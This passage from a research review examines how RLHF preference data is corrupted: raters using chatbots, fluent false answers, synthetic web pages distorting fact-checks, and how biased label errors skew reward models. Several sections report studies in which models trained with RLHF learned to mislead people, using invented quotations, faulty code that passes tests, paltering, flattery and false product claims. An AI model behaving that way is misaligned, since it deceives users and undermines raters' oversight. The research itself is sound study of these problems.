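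Minority views can disappear in the same way. If 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% a detailed one, and half of each group defer to a chatbot that always picks the short one, the recorded split will be 85% to 15%. Studies of written answers show signs of this narrowing. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, requests for deletion appeared in 29.6% of the answers that seemed human and 11.1% of those that seemed to come from a model. The suspected model answers covered more themes but were more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that the synthetic summaries were more alike than the human ones.

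The developer may also miss out on knowledge that the model lacks. Developers hire nurses to rate medical answers because a nurse may know, for example, that a textbook procedure fails in practice. If the nurse pastes both answers into a chatbot, the rating can only reflect what the chatbot has learned. The chatbot may also have been trained on much the same web pages as the model that wrote the answers, in which case both could miss the same error, such as a myth about draining sinks.

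### When a model is the better rater

A serious counterargument is that models are often good at this work. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models matched or beat online workers at labelling text, though most of the tasks used simple labels and needed little complex judgement. In the experiment on summaries, the synthetic ones kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31.2% for the human ones, so a hurried worker may well produce a better summary with a chatbot than without one.

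The evidence on preferences is thinner. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared how trained in-house experts, outside raters and GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, with ties allowed. The outside raters agreed with the experts on 70% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64%. GPT-4 agreed with the outside raters on only 44%, so replacing them with GPT-4 would have changed many of the judgments. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may have closed the gap with the experts, at least on questions that have a correct answer.

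But a developer who wants a model's ratings can generate them at lower cost, with a model and instructions it chooses. When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays the human price for ratings from an unknown model. Developers can also use human ratings to check how well their AI judges perform. If some of the ratings labeled as human came from a similar model, the judges will seem closer to human raters than they are, as GPT-4 did when its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

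## Why raters approve fluent but false answers

Even raters who never use a chatbot make mistakes, and well-written false answers may fool them more often than badly written ones. Raters who know the subject can check each answer against what they know. Other raters have to look things up, which takes time, or go by how the answers read.

### Judging without knowing

The rater in the opening example probably started with what they already knew, and the false answer's correct remark about storms made it somewhat more credible. Next they would have looked for contradictions and obvious mistakes, and found none. Without time to search the web, they had to rely on cues on the screen, such as which answer was longer, tidier, more confident, easier to read or closer to what they already believed.

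*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreeable or long. Some of the evidence on agreement comes from preference data that Anthropic released. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The rater may not share those beliefs, except when users rate the answers to their own questions.

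Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, for example because they have seen it before or because the print stands out clearly from the page. A common explanation is that familiar facts are easy to process, so people mistake ease for familiarity and treat familiarity as a sign of truth. A well-organised answer in clear sentences could seem truer for the same reason. But the classic experiments used short trivia statements, so we can't infer from them how much fluency sways a rater comparing two full answers.

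Relying on polish can be reasonable for a rater and still harm the training data. Suppose a rater who knows nothing about the subjects sees 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and the true answer is the more polished one in 650 of them. By always picking the more polished answer, the rater will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But guesses would show no preference for polish, while this rater's choices favour it in every pair, so a reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward only polish.

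Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal which cues they used. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then write down their reasons. In a fifth of the trials, the page where they gave their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice or did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant, who had preferred a careful explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it counted the sun among the objects in the night sky.

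The participants saw only one answer on that page, so some may have forgotten the details of their choice. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. The experiment shows that a sensible written reason is weak evidence of how a rater reached a decision, but it doesn't show that the original choices were bad.

### Lists, length and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for surface features more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They examined 2,500 records from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

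The researchers describe these as human choices, but Skywork pools several datasets, and not all of them consist of human choices. The percentages also don't separate the effect of style from that of content. An answer with technical terms may have won because its author knew more.

To isolate style, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were online workers who had passed a test for AI tasks, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

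People disliked padding and needless jargon, preferring the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the one with more jargon higher in 47.5%. When one version used a list, the reward models scored it higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often.

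The results on length suggest that raters don't reward long answers just for being long. In ordinary preference data, longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model can learn to score length highly even if raters were looking for substance. It may then give padded answers high scores even though raters notice that the extra words add nothing.

These percentages imperfectly measure how much reward models exaggerate human tastes. A reward model that gave every list a small bonus would score the list higher in nearly every otherwise equal pair, even if it had correctly learned that people choose lists only 65% of the time. But this effect can't explain the results on length, where reward models tend to favor the opposite of what people choose.

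When acting as judges, the chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may behave differently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual examples. For jargon, for example, they took existing records in which neither answer had much of it and used GPT-4o to add some to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model on several hundred of these new cases, in which the answer with jargon lost. Across the five features, this reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, with almost no effect on their performance on a general test of reward models.

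Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The drop for length was only 3.4 points, which could be chance. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These increases could also be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the reward models had not overvalued lists or flattery to begin with, so the new examples made the models undervalue them. Developers therefore need to measure what people prefer before they correct a supposed bias.

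### How many wrong answers get through

The pairs in that study differed in style but not in truth. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether people accept false answers and whether RLHF makes people accept more of them. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge answers to reading questions, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

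After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With a general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later paper that discusses the results. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

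| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

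The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so laziness does not explain the change. The answers had become more convincing. In the reading task, the model's arguments had fewer contradictions and used invented quotations and statistics to support wrong choices. In the programming task, faulty programs passed all of the simple tests that the programmers wrote, and the code was harder to follow.

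Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with that conclusion. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

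Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, so most of the gain came from access to the text.

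This is strong evidence against the claim that standard RLHF produced the original result, at least in the setting they tested. They did not repeat the training with the other reward model or in the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. They also did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen's team has defended the missing passages as realistic, since human raters often can't read long sources either. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should be unable to read the passage.

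The measurements of the human judges are still useful. Even before RLHF, readers accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers, which is not much better than a coin toss, and the flaws in the RLHF code can't account for that. The increase after RLHF also shows that more persuasive arguments fool more people, whatever made the arguments persuasive. But we can't infer from it how often normal training would produce such arguments.

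### High ratings for misleading answers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied answers given without concern for the truth, including misleading answers that aren't strictly false. Their main test was a simulated online shop. An assistant receives the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks which product has a particular feature. In some cases the assistant's information lists the feature as absent, and in others it omits the feature.

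Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the feature was missing and 20.9% of cases where the information was absent. After RLHF, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of those cases. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers now receiving the top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase.

The paper also found that several kinds of misleading language became more common after RLHF. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, rose the most, by 57.8%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. In one example, a customer insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The original model recommended the cheapest one with such a filter. After RLHF, the model recommended a cheaper one whose filter type was unknown,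 saying that it "may meet your requirement".

Most or all of the evaluators behind these results were models, not people. The RLHF models came from an earlier project, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the customer and supplied the preferences instead of people. For *Machine Bullshit*, another model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. The researchers had 1,200 people check a sample of its labels. The labels matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases, although the people often disagreed with one another. *Machine Bullshit* does not state who gave the satisfaction ratings, but a model probably did, since the earlier project used a simulated customer. The rise in satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of what human raters would approve.

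*RLHS* also included a separate test with 200 people. Some shopped with the help of a model trained on immediate ratings. Others used a model trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after finding out whether the product met their needs. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants first gave the two models similar scores, 3.74 and 3.69. After they learned whether their purchases had the feature they wanted, the score for the model trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other model's score barely changed, at 3.71. Of the participants who used the first model, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of those who used the second.

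These shoppers could not tell the misleading assistant from the more honest one until they saw the results. They also could not look up the products, because the experiment hid the features from them. Raters who can check a claim should do better, though that depends on how they check.

### Time, expertise and help with checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, an easier task than judging a whole answer. The workers could search the web, and they completed about 25 sentences an hour. Their verdicts matched those of a more careful group of raters 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several workers raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7% on the same sentences.

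The human majority was still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%. Leaving these sentences to the human workers and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, which rose to 91.3% when the workers could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. If the workers judged the same 280 sentences both times, their own accuracy must have risen to about 85%.

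When the researchers also showed the workers the AI's verdict and its confidence, the workers relied on the AI too much. As the workers got better at the task, the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them more strongly made them less accurate.

Two studies from 2026 also support showing people the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the claims were deliberately false. People who saw three relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as those who saw the whole article, and they were faster. People who saw an explanation written by a language model were also fast, but they missed more errors.

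This comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. A model free to criticise the answers might have helped more. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared different kinds of AI explanation in a fact-checking task and likewise found that access to the underlying evidence strongly affected people's decisions.

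There is much less evidence on expertise and extra time. No published study from 2026 appears to isolate the effect of either on raters who compare chatbot answers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their judges' skill. Their reading task provides some indirect evidence about time. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit, so careful readers can solve such questions together, and much of the error in the three-minute version probably came from the rush. More time would help less with a medical claim that the rater lacks the training to assess.

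### What better models and synthetic media change

People relied on appearances long before generative models existed, and raters would still approve fluent but false answers if the web contained no synthetic text. If a developer could freeze the web as it was in 2021 and keep improving its models, the models would make fewer clumsy mistakes, and their remaining false answers would look more like true ones. Jain and colleagues expect checking to become harder as models improve, but they did not measure how much harder.

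Better models also give fewer false answers, so raters may approve fewer errors overall. Suppose an older model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and raters accept 10 of them. A newer model gets 8 wrong, but these are so convincing that raters accept 6. Raters now accept fewer errors, but they catch only a quarter of the errors instead of half, so their feedback is less useful for correcting the model.

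Fluent writing may also be a less reliable sign of accuracy than it used to be. A clear, well-organised explanation once took time to write, and people who made that effort often knew the subject. Chatbots now make that effort unnecessary, so raters who learned to trust good writing when people wrote nearly all of it may now trust it too much.

People who read chatbot answers every day may instead grow tired of tidy formatting and confident phrases. The online workers in Bharadwaj's study, who had all qualified for AI tasks, rejected padding and jargon but still liked lists. No published study has tracked whether raters' trust in polished writing has changed since chatbots became common, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

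## How a polluted web affects what raters believe and check

A rater who distrusts a polished answer can look up the facts, but the search may lead to pages that repeat the answer's mistake. If a model wrote those pages, synthetic media can distort preference data even when the rater works honestly. For that to happen, raters have to come across synthetic falsehoods, either in everyday reading or while checking an answer, believe them, and choose a different answer as a result.

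A web full of synthetic text need not produce many bad ratings, because raters may check only some answers, find false pages in only some searches, and change their choice in only some of those cases. In a hypothetical example, raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers that differ on a checkable fact, and search the web for 300 of them. If 30 of those searches turn up a synthetic page with the wrong fact, and the page changes the rater's choice in 10 cases, only 1% of the records change. The harm could still be serious on obscure subjects. If the few pages about a rare disease all repeat one false claim, raters who check will tend to make the same mistake, which systematically biases the labels.

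### Whether people notice synthetic media

Raters could partly protect themselves by distrusting pages that look machine-written, but most people are bad at telling which ones are. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell synthetic text, images or voices from real ones. Only eight of the studies' 34 accuracy estimates were clearly better than chance: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

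The result for text is weaker than it looks, because many of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, too few to tell a modest ability from guessing. In one of them, two experienced readers of university applications identified 97% and 99% of the synthetic statements, but with only two participants, the result doesn't count as clearly better than chance. Warnings may also improve detection. In a small experiment on conversations, people identified their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew it might be a chatbot, and 52% if they didn't. A rater who opens a search result usually gets no such warning.

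Some people are very good at recognising synthetic text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read articles, half of them synthetic. Four of the freelancers never used language models or used them only for purposes other than writing. They flagged 57% of the synthetic articles and about 52% of the human ones as synthetic, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five, who often used language models for writing, flagged 93% of the synthetic articles and only about 4% of the human ones.

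Those five judged 300 articles in total, some of which a model had paraphrased or written to sound human. Their majority vote was wrong only once. They noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial", and formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic endings. But one of the five recognised none of the 30 synthetic articles in the last and hardest batch. The researchers had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, so the results don't show how common this skill is. Professional raters, who read chatbot answers all day, may have a similar skill, but the study didn't include any.

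Tiredness might make raters worse at spotting synthetic sources. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people could not tell synthetic news from human news, and that after about 30 items their accuracy fell and they increasingly called items fake. A rater who tired in the same way would reject true sources along with false ones. The evidence is thin because about 98% of the items were synthetic, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The published numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318.

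For images, accuracy depends heavily on the generator. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 people classified 85.2% of portraits correctly when the synthetic ones came from two generators available in July 2025. In a study of landscapes and buildings that Ramos reviewed, people recognised 63.7% of the synthetic images overall but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev. Voices also remain difficult to identify, despite the better results in the review. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time and identified a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60% of the time.

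A rater who could identify synthetic text perfectly would still not know which pages are false, because people also write false pages and many synthetic pages are accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no measurable fall in the web's accuracy as synthetic text spread, so a rater who rejected every synthetic page would probably discard a lot of correct information.

### What turns up in a search

Raters who look things up will probably come across synthetic pages, especially if they use AI search engines, which search the web and write an answer with citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram's commercial detector flagged about 16% of these as machine-written.

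The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of the 105 articles the researchers tested it on from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of machine-written pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages were machine-written. That is close to the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web as a whole, so these services do not seem to avoid synthetic pages much.

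The detector flagged 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. Nearly all of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites, often from sites that the services cited only once or twice. Raters are unlikely to know these sites, so they can't judge them by reputation. The audit shows that raters may encounter synthetic sources, but Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

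Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to search results as synthetic pages multiply. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then added 20 synthetic pages per question, one at a time, until two thirds of the pages were synthetic. They ranked the pages using two methods: BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a page's words match the query, and a small language model.

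In one version, the synthetic pages imitated content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to attract visitors from search engines. A language model combined several of the original pages into a new article and included their distinctive keywords. By the end, about 80% of the top ten results were synthetic under either ranking method. A language model that answered the questions from these results stayed about as accurate as before, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the other method. The synthetic pages were correct more often than the originals (67% compared with 52%).

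In the other version, a model wrote fluent pages and then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When BM25 ranked the results, these adversarial pages took up 24% of the top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19% at the end. The language model ranker kept nearly all of them out. Accuracy with BM25 fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 65.6%, because the model that wrote the answers rarely cited the false pages.

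The false pages made up two thirds of the pool but less than a fifth of the top results, so these numbers are less alarming than they first seem. But BM25 can't detect errors. It probably ranked the false pages low because, unlike the content-farm pages, they were written without using the original pages or their keywords. Someone who copied those keywords might get false pages ranked much higher. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate expert manipulation.

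The simulation involved no people, so it can't show how human readers would respond. A language model ignored most of the false pages, but a hurried rater might not. Even the accurate content-farm pages could mislead raters. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) found that online workers who check claims tend to pick a source from the first page of results, though not always the top one. If most of that page consists of rewrites of the same two articles, a rater may find three sources that agree only because they all repeat one article, and any mistake in that article will look well confirmed.

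### What searching does to people's judgement

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that checking can backfire. In five experiments, Americans judged popular news stories, most of them only a few days old. The researchers treated professional fact-checkers' most common verdict on each story as the correct answer. They compared people who searched online for evidence with people who did not, or compared the same people's verdicts before and after a search.

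The table shows how many percentage points searching changed the share of "true" verdicts on stories. The percentages in brackets are the change relative to the share without a search.

| Study | Comparison | False stories called true | True stories called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, stories up to 48 hours old | +5.7 (19%) | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after, stories up to 48 hours old | +7.1 (22%) | +2.1 (could be chance) |
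| 3 | Same people before and after, stories several months old | +6.6 (18%) | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 (20%) | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5 | Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in all five studies. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false story rated it true after searching. But the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When the researchers kept only the false stories with a firmer verdict, the effect was in the same direction but could have been due to chance in two of the first four studies.

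In study 5, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Belief in false stories was higher among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites than in the group that did not search, but it was no higher among people who saw only very reliable sites. This suggests that the unreliable results caused the effect, but it doesn't prove it, because people chose their own search terms and those who found unreliable sites may have differed in other ways.

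The search terms strongly affected the results. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false story, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a story that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included the word "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. The researchers use the term "data voids" for gaps in reliable coverage like this one. A rater who pastes an odd phrase from a chatbot's answer into a search engine could get unreliable results for the same reason.

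Aslett and colleagues ran these experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and did not record how the misleading pages were produced. Most of the pages were probably not synthetic. The experiments therefore show that poor sources may mislead people who check, but not that synthetic media have made the problem worse.

Searching for evidence can also improve raters' judgments. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were. One group only read the articles, while another also had to search for evidence and submit the best link. The average rating of about eight workers who only read predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist's did. Among workers who searched, between three and four were enough.

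The two sets of results are compatible because Resnick and colleagues measured agreement across all articles, so workers could score better overall while making more mistakes on the false ones. The group that searched may also have been more careful to begin with, because 28% of its recruits passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read.

The effect of searching on preference data depends on whether it helps raters tell true from false, not just on whether it makes them more trusting. A rater compares two answers, so a search that makes both equally more believable may not change the choice. In studies 1 and 5, searching raised belief in true stories somewhat more than in false ones, while in studies 2, 3 and 4 it raised belief in false stories more. It is unclear from these results whether searching would make raters choose false answers more often, and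 no participants compared two chatbot answers.

### Beliefs and tastes that raters bring with them

Raters don't look everything up, so what they have read or seen before the task also matters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a model can pass a bias on to people. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers then classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

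A new group did the same task, giving their own answer each time before seeing the model's. Before they had seen any of the model's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the final round. The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead.

The model had exaggerated the bias because the human labels were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect labels with the same slight lean towards "more sad", the lean stayed at three points. When they used random labels with that lean, the model answered "more sad" every time, since always giving the more common label was the best strategy it could learn.

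This is good evidence that people can absorb a model's bias without noticing. But unlike a rater who reads a few synthetic articles, the participants saw the model's answer 300 times, on ambiguous judgements about which they had little other information. Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgement improved when they worked with an accurate model, so exposure to models can correct beliefs as well as distort them.

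Experiments with writing assistants test more everyday opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes how Maurice Jakesch asked over 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media are good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

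*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which participants' stated views again moved towards the assistant's. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Reading a synthetic web page is more like reading a ready-made argument, so its effect on a rater is probably smaller. Raters who let a chatbot draft their critiques may be influenced more. But all of these experiments concerned opinions, and people may be harder to sway on facts they know.

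Synthetic media could also change what raters like. Ramos notes that evaluators often judged synthetic documents better than human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers rated synthetic poems above human poems for rhythm and beauty, although they identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time. Such studies show that some readers already like how models write, but they compare texts at one point in time, so they can't show whether reading more synthetic text makes people like it more.

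### An experiment that would test the whole chain

No published experiment appears to test the whole process by which polluted sources affect preference data. Resnick and colleagues came closest. They varied whether raters searched and then measured the ratings, but they did not vary source quality, and their raters scored single articles instead of choosing between answers.

A full test would need a search engine whose results the researchers control. Raters would compare pairs of answers to factual questions, one true and one false, with the more polished style assigned at random. One group would search only pages from before 2022. A second would also find accurate synthetic pages, and a third would find synthetic pages that support the false answer. A control group would find the same false claims on pages written by people, which would show whether it matters that a model wrote them.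 Since generative models mainly make falsehoods easier to produce, the researchers should also vary how many of the top ten results support the false answer.

Such an experiment would be affordable. If raters normally choose the true answer in 75% of pairs, about 1,250 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The researchers would need somewhat more because judgements by the same rater are not independent. They should ask raters what they believe before and after the search, record which pages they open, and tell them the correct answers afterwards.

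The last step would be to train a reward model on each group's choices and test it on questions that no rater had seen. The raters' mistakes might affect only the subjects they had searched for, or they might teach the reward model to prefer a certain kind of false answer on other subjects too.

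## How bad ratings change the trained model

The damage that wrong ratings do to a trained model depends more on whether they favour the same kind of answer than on how many there are. A modest number of ratings skewed by a popular myth or a chatbot's habit can do more harm than a large number of misclicks.

Most of the research does not cover where rating errors come from. Researchers usually swap some of the labels in existing preference data and measure the damage to the trained model. Their results show what bad ratings do to a model, but not whether synthetic media causes bad ratings.

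### Errors that fall equally on all answers

Suppose careful raters prefer the true answer about the sink with probability p, and accidents then reverse a share e of all choices, whatever the answers say. The true answer wins if a rater prefers it and no accident happens, or if a rater prefers the false answer and an accident reverses the choice:

observed preference = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = (1 - 2e)p + e

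Suppose raters would prefer the true answer 80% of the time if they made no errors (p = 0.8), but random errors reverse 20% of their choices (e = 0.2). The observed preference is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 0.68. The gap between the two answers' scores equals the log odds of the preference, so it shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The reward model still scores the true answer higher, and would do so at any error rate below one half, because random errors pull the preference towards 50% but never past it. At an error rate of one half, every preference becomes 50% and the reward model scores both answers equally.

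Developers can make up for random errors with more data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a simplified case in which the training method corrects for the errors. If the error rate is e, this method needs roughly 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many comparisons as training on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

To measure the effect of random errors, Wu took about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them, and trained two small reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at an error rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in untouched test comparisons, fell much less. For the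 smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at an error rate of 10% and by 4.5 points at 30%.

The formula explains the difference. If 95% of careful raters prefer an answer and 16% of the labels are wrong, 81% of the labels still favor that answer. The gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.94 to about 1.4, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and the same one still does. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore overlook a fairly high error rate. Wu could detect errors in 10% of the labels by comparing several models trained on corrupted labels with models trained on the original data, but developers rarely have a clean version of their data.

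To test whether the smaller gap matters in use, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The picks got worse as the error rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than random, as the formula predicts. Yet even the model trained with half the labels swapped gave its own picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress. Wu did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

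Large errors can also go unnoticed in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people discovered only months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

### Errors that favour the same kind of answer

Now suppose that a share s of the ratings comes from a biased source, such as raters who all consult the same chatbot, and that this source prefers the true answer with probability q. The other raters still prefer it with probability p:

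observed preference = (1 - s)p + sq

Suppose unbiased raters prefer the true answer 70% of the time and biased raters prefer it 20% of the time. Each percentage point of ratings that comes from biased raters then lowers the observed preference for the true answer by half a percentage point. That preference falls to 50% when biased raters supply 40% of the ratings, and beyond that the reward model scores the false answer higher. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of raters only makes the wrong ranking more statistically certain.

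The order reverses once s exceeds (p - 0.5)/(p - q). The table shows this threshold for several cases.

| Other raters who prefer the true answer | Threshold if the biased source prefers the truth 20% of the time | Threshold if it prefers the truth 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 67% |
| 55% | 14% | 33% |

Bad ratings most easily reverse the order of two answers when careful raters are almost evenly split. If the source of the bad ratings guesses at random, picking the true answer half the time, the order never reverses, because guesses only add noise.

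Most of these thresholds are far above 1%, the share of ordinary Prolific submissions to which ChatGPT had contributed. But what matters is biased ratings' share of the ratings on one kind of question, which can be higher than their share of the whole dataset. If 10% of the ratings in a dataset concern rare diseases, and 5% of the ratings are biased and all of those concern rare diseases, then half of the ratings on rare diseases are biased.

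Wu also tested whether the same number of errors does more harm on some comparisons than on others. One run swapped the 30% of labels with the widest score gaps (the clear comparisons), and another swapped the 30% with the narrowest (the close ones). Errors on the clear comparisons left the reward signal largely intact, while errors on the close ones nearly destroyed it. The smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the original model after the errors on close comparisons, compared with 23% after the errors on clear ones. The result comes from two small models and one dataset, but it suggests that an overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage.

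### How consistent real ratings are

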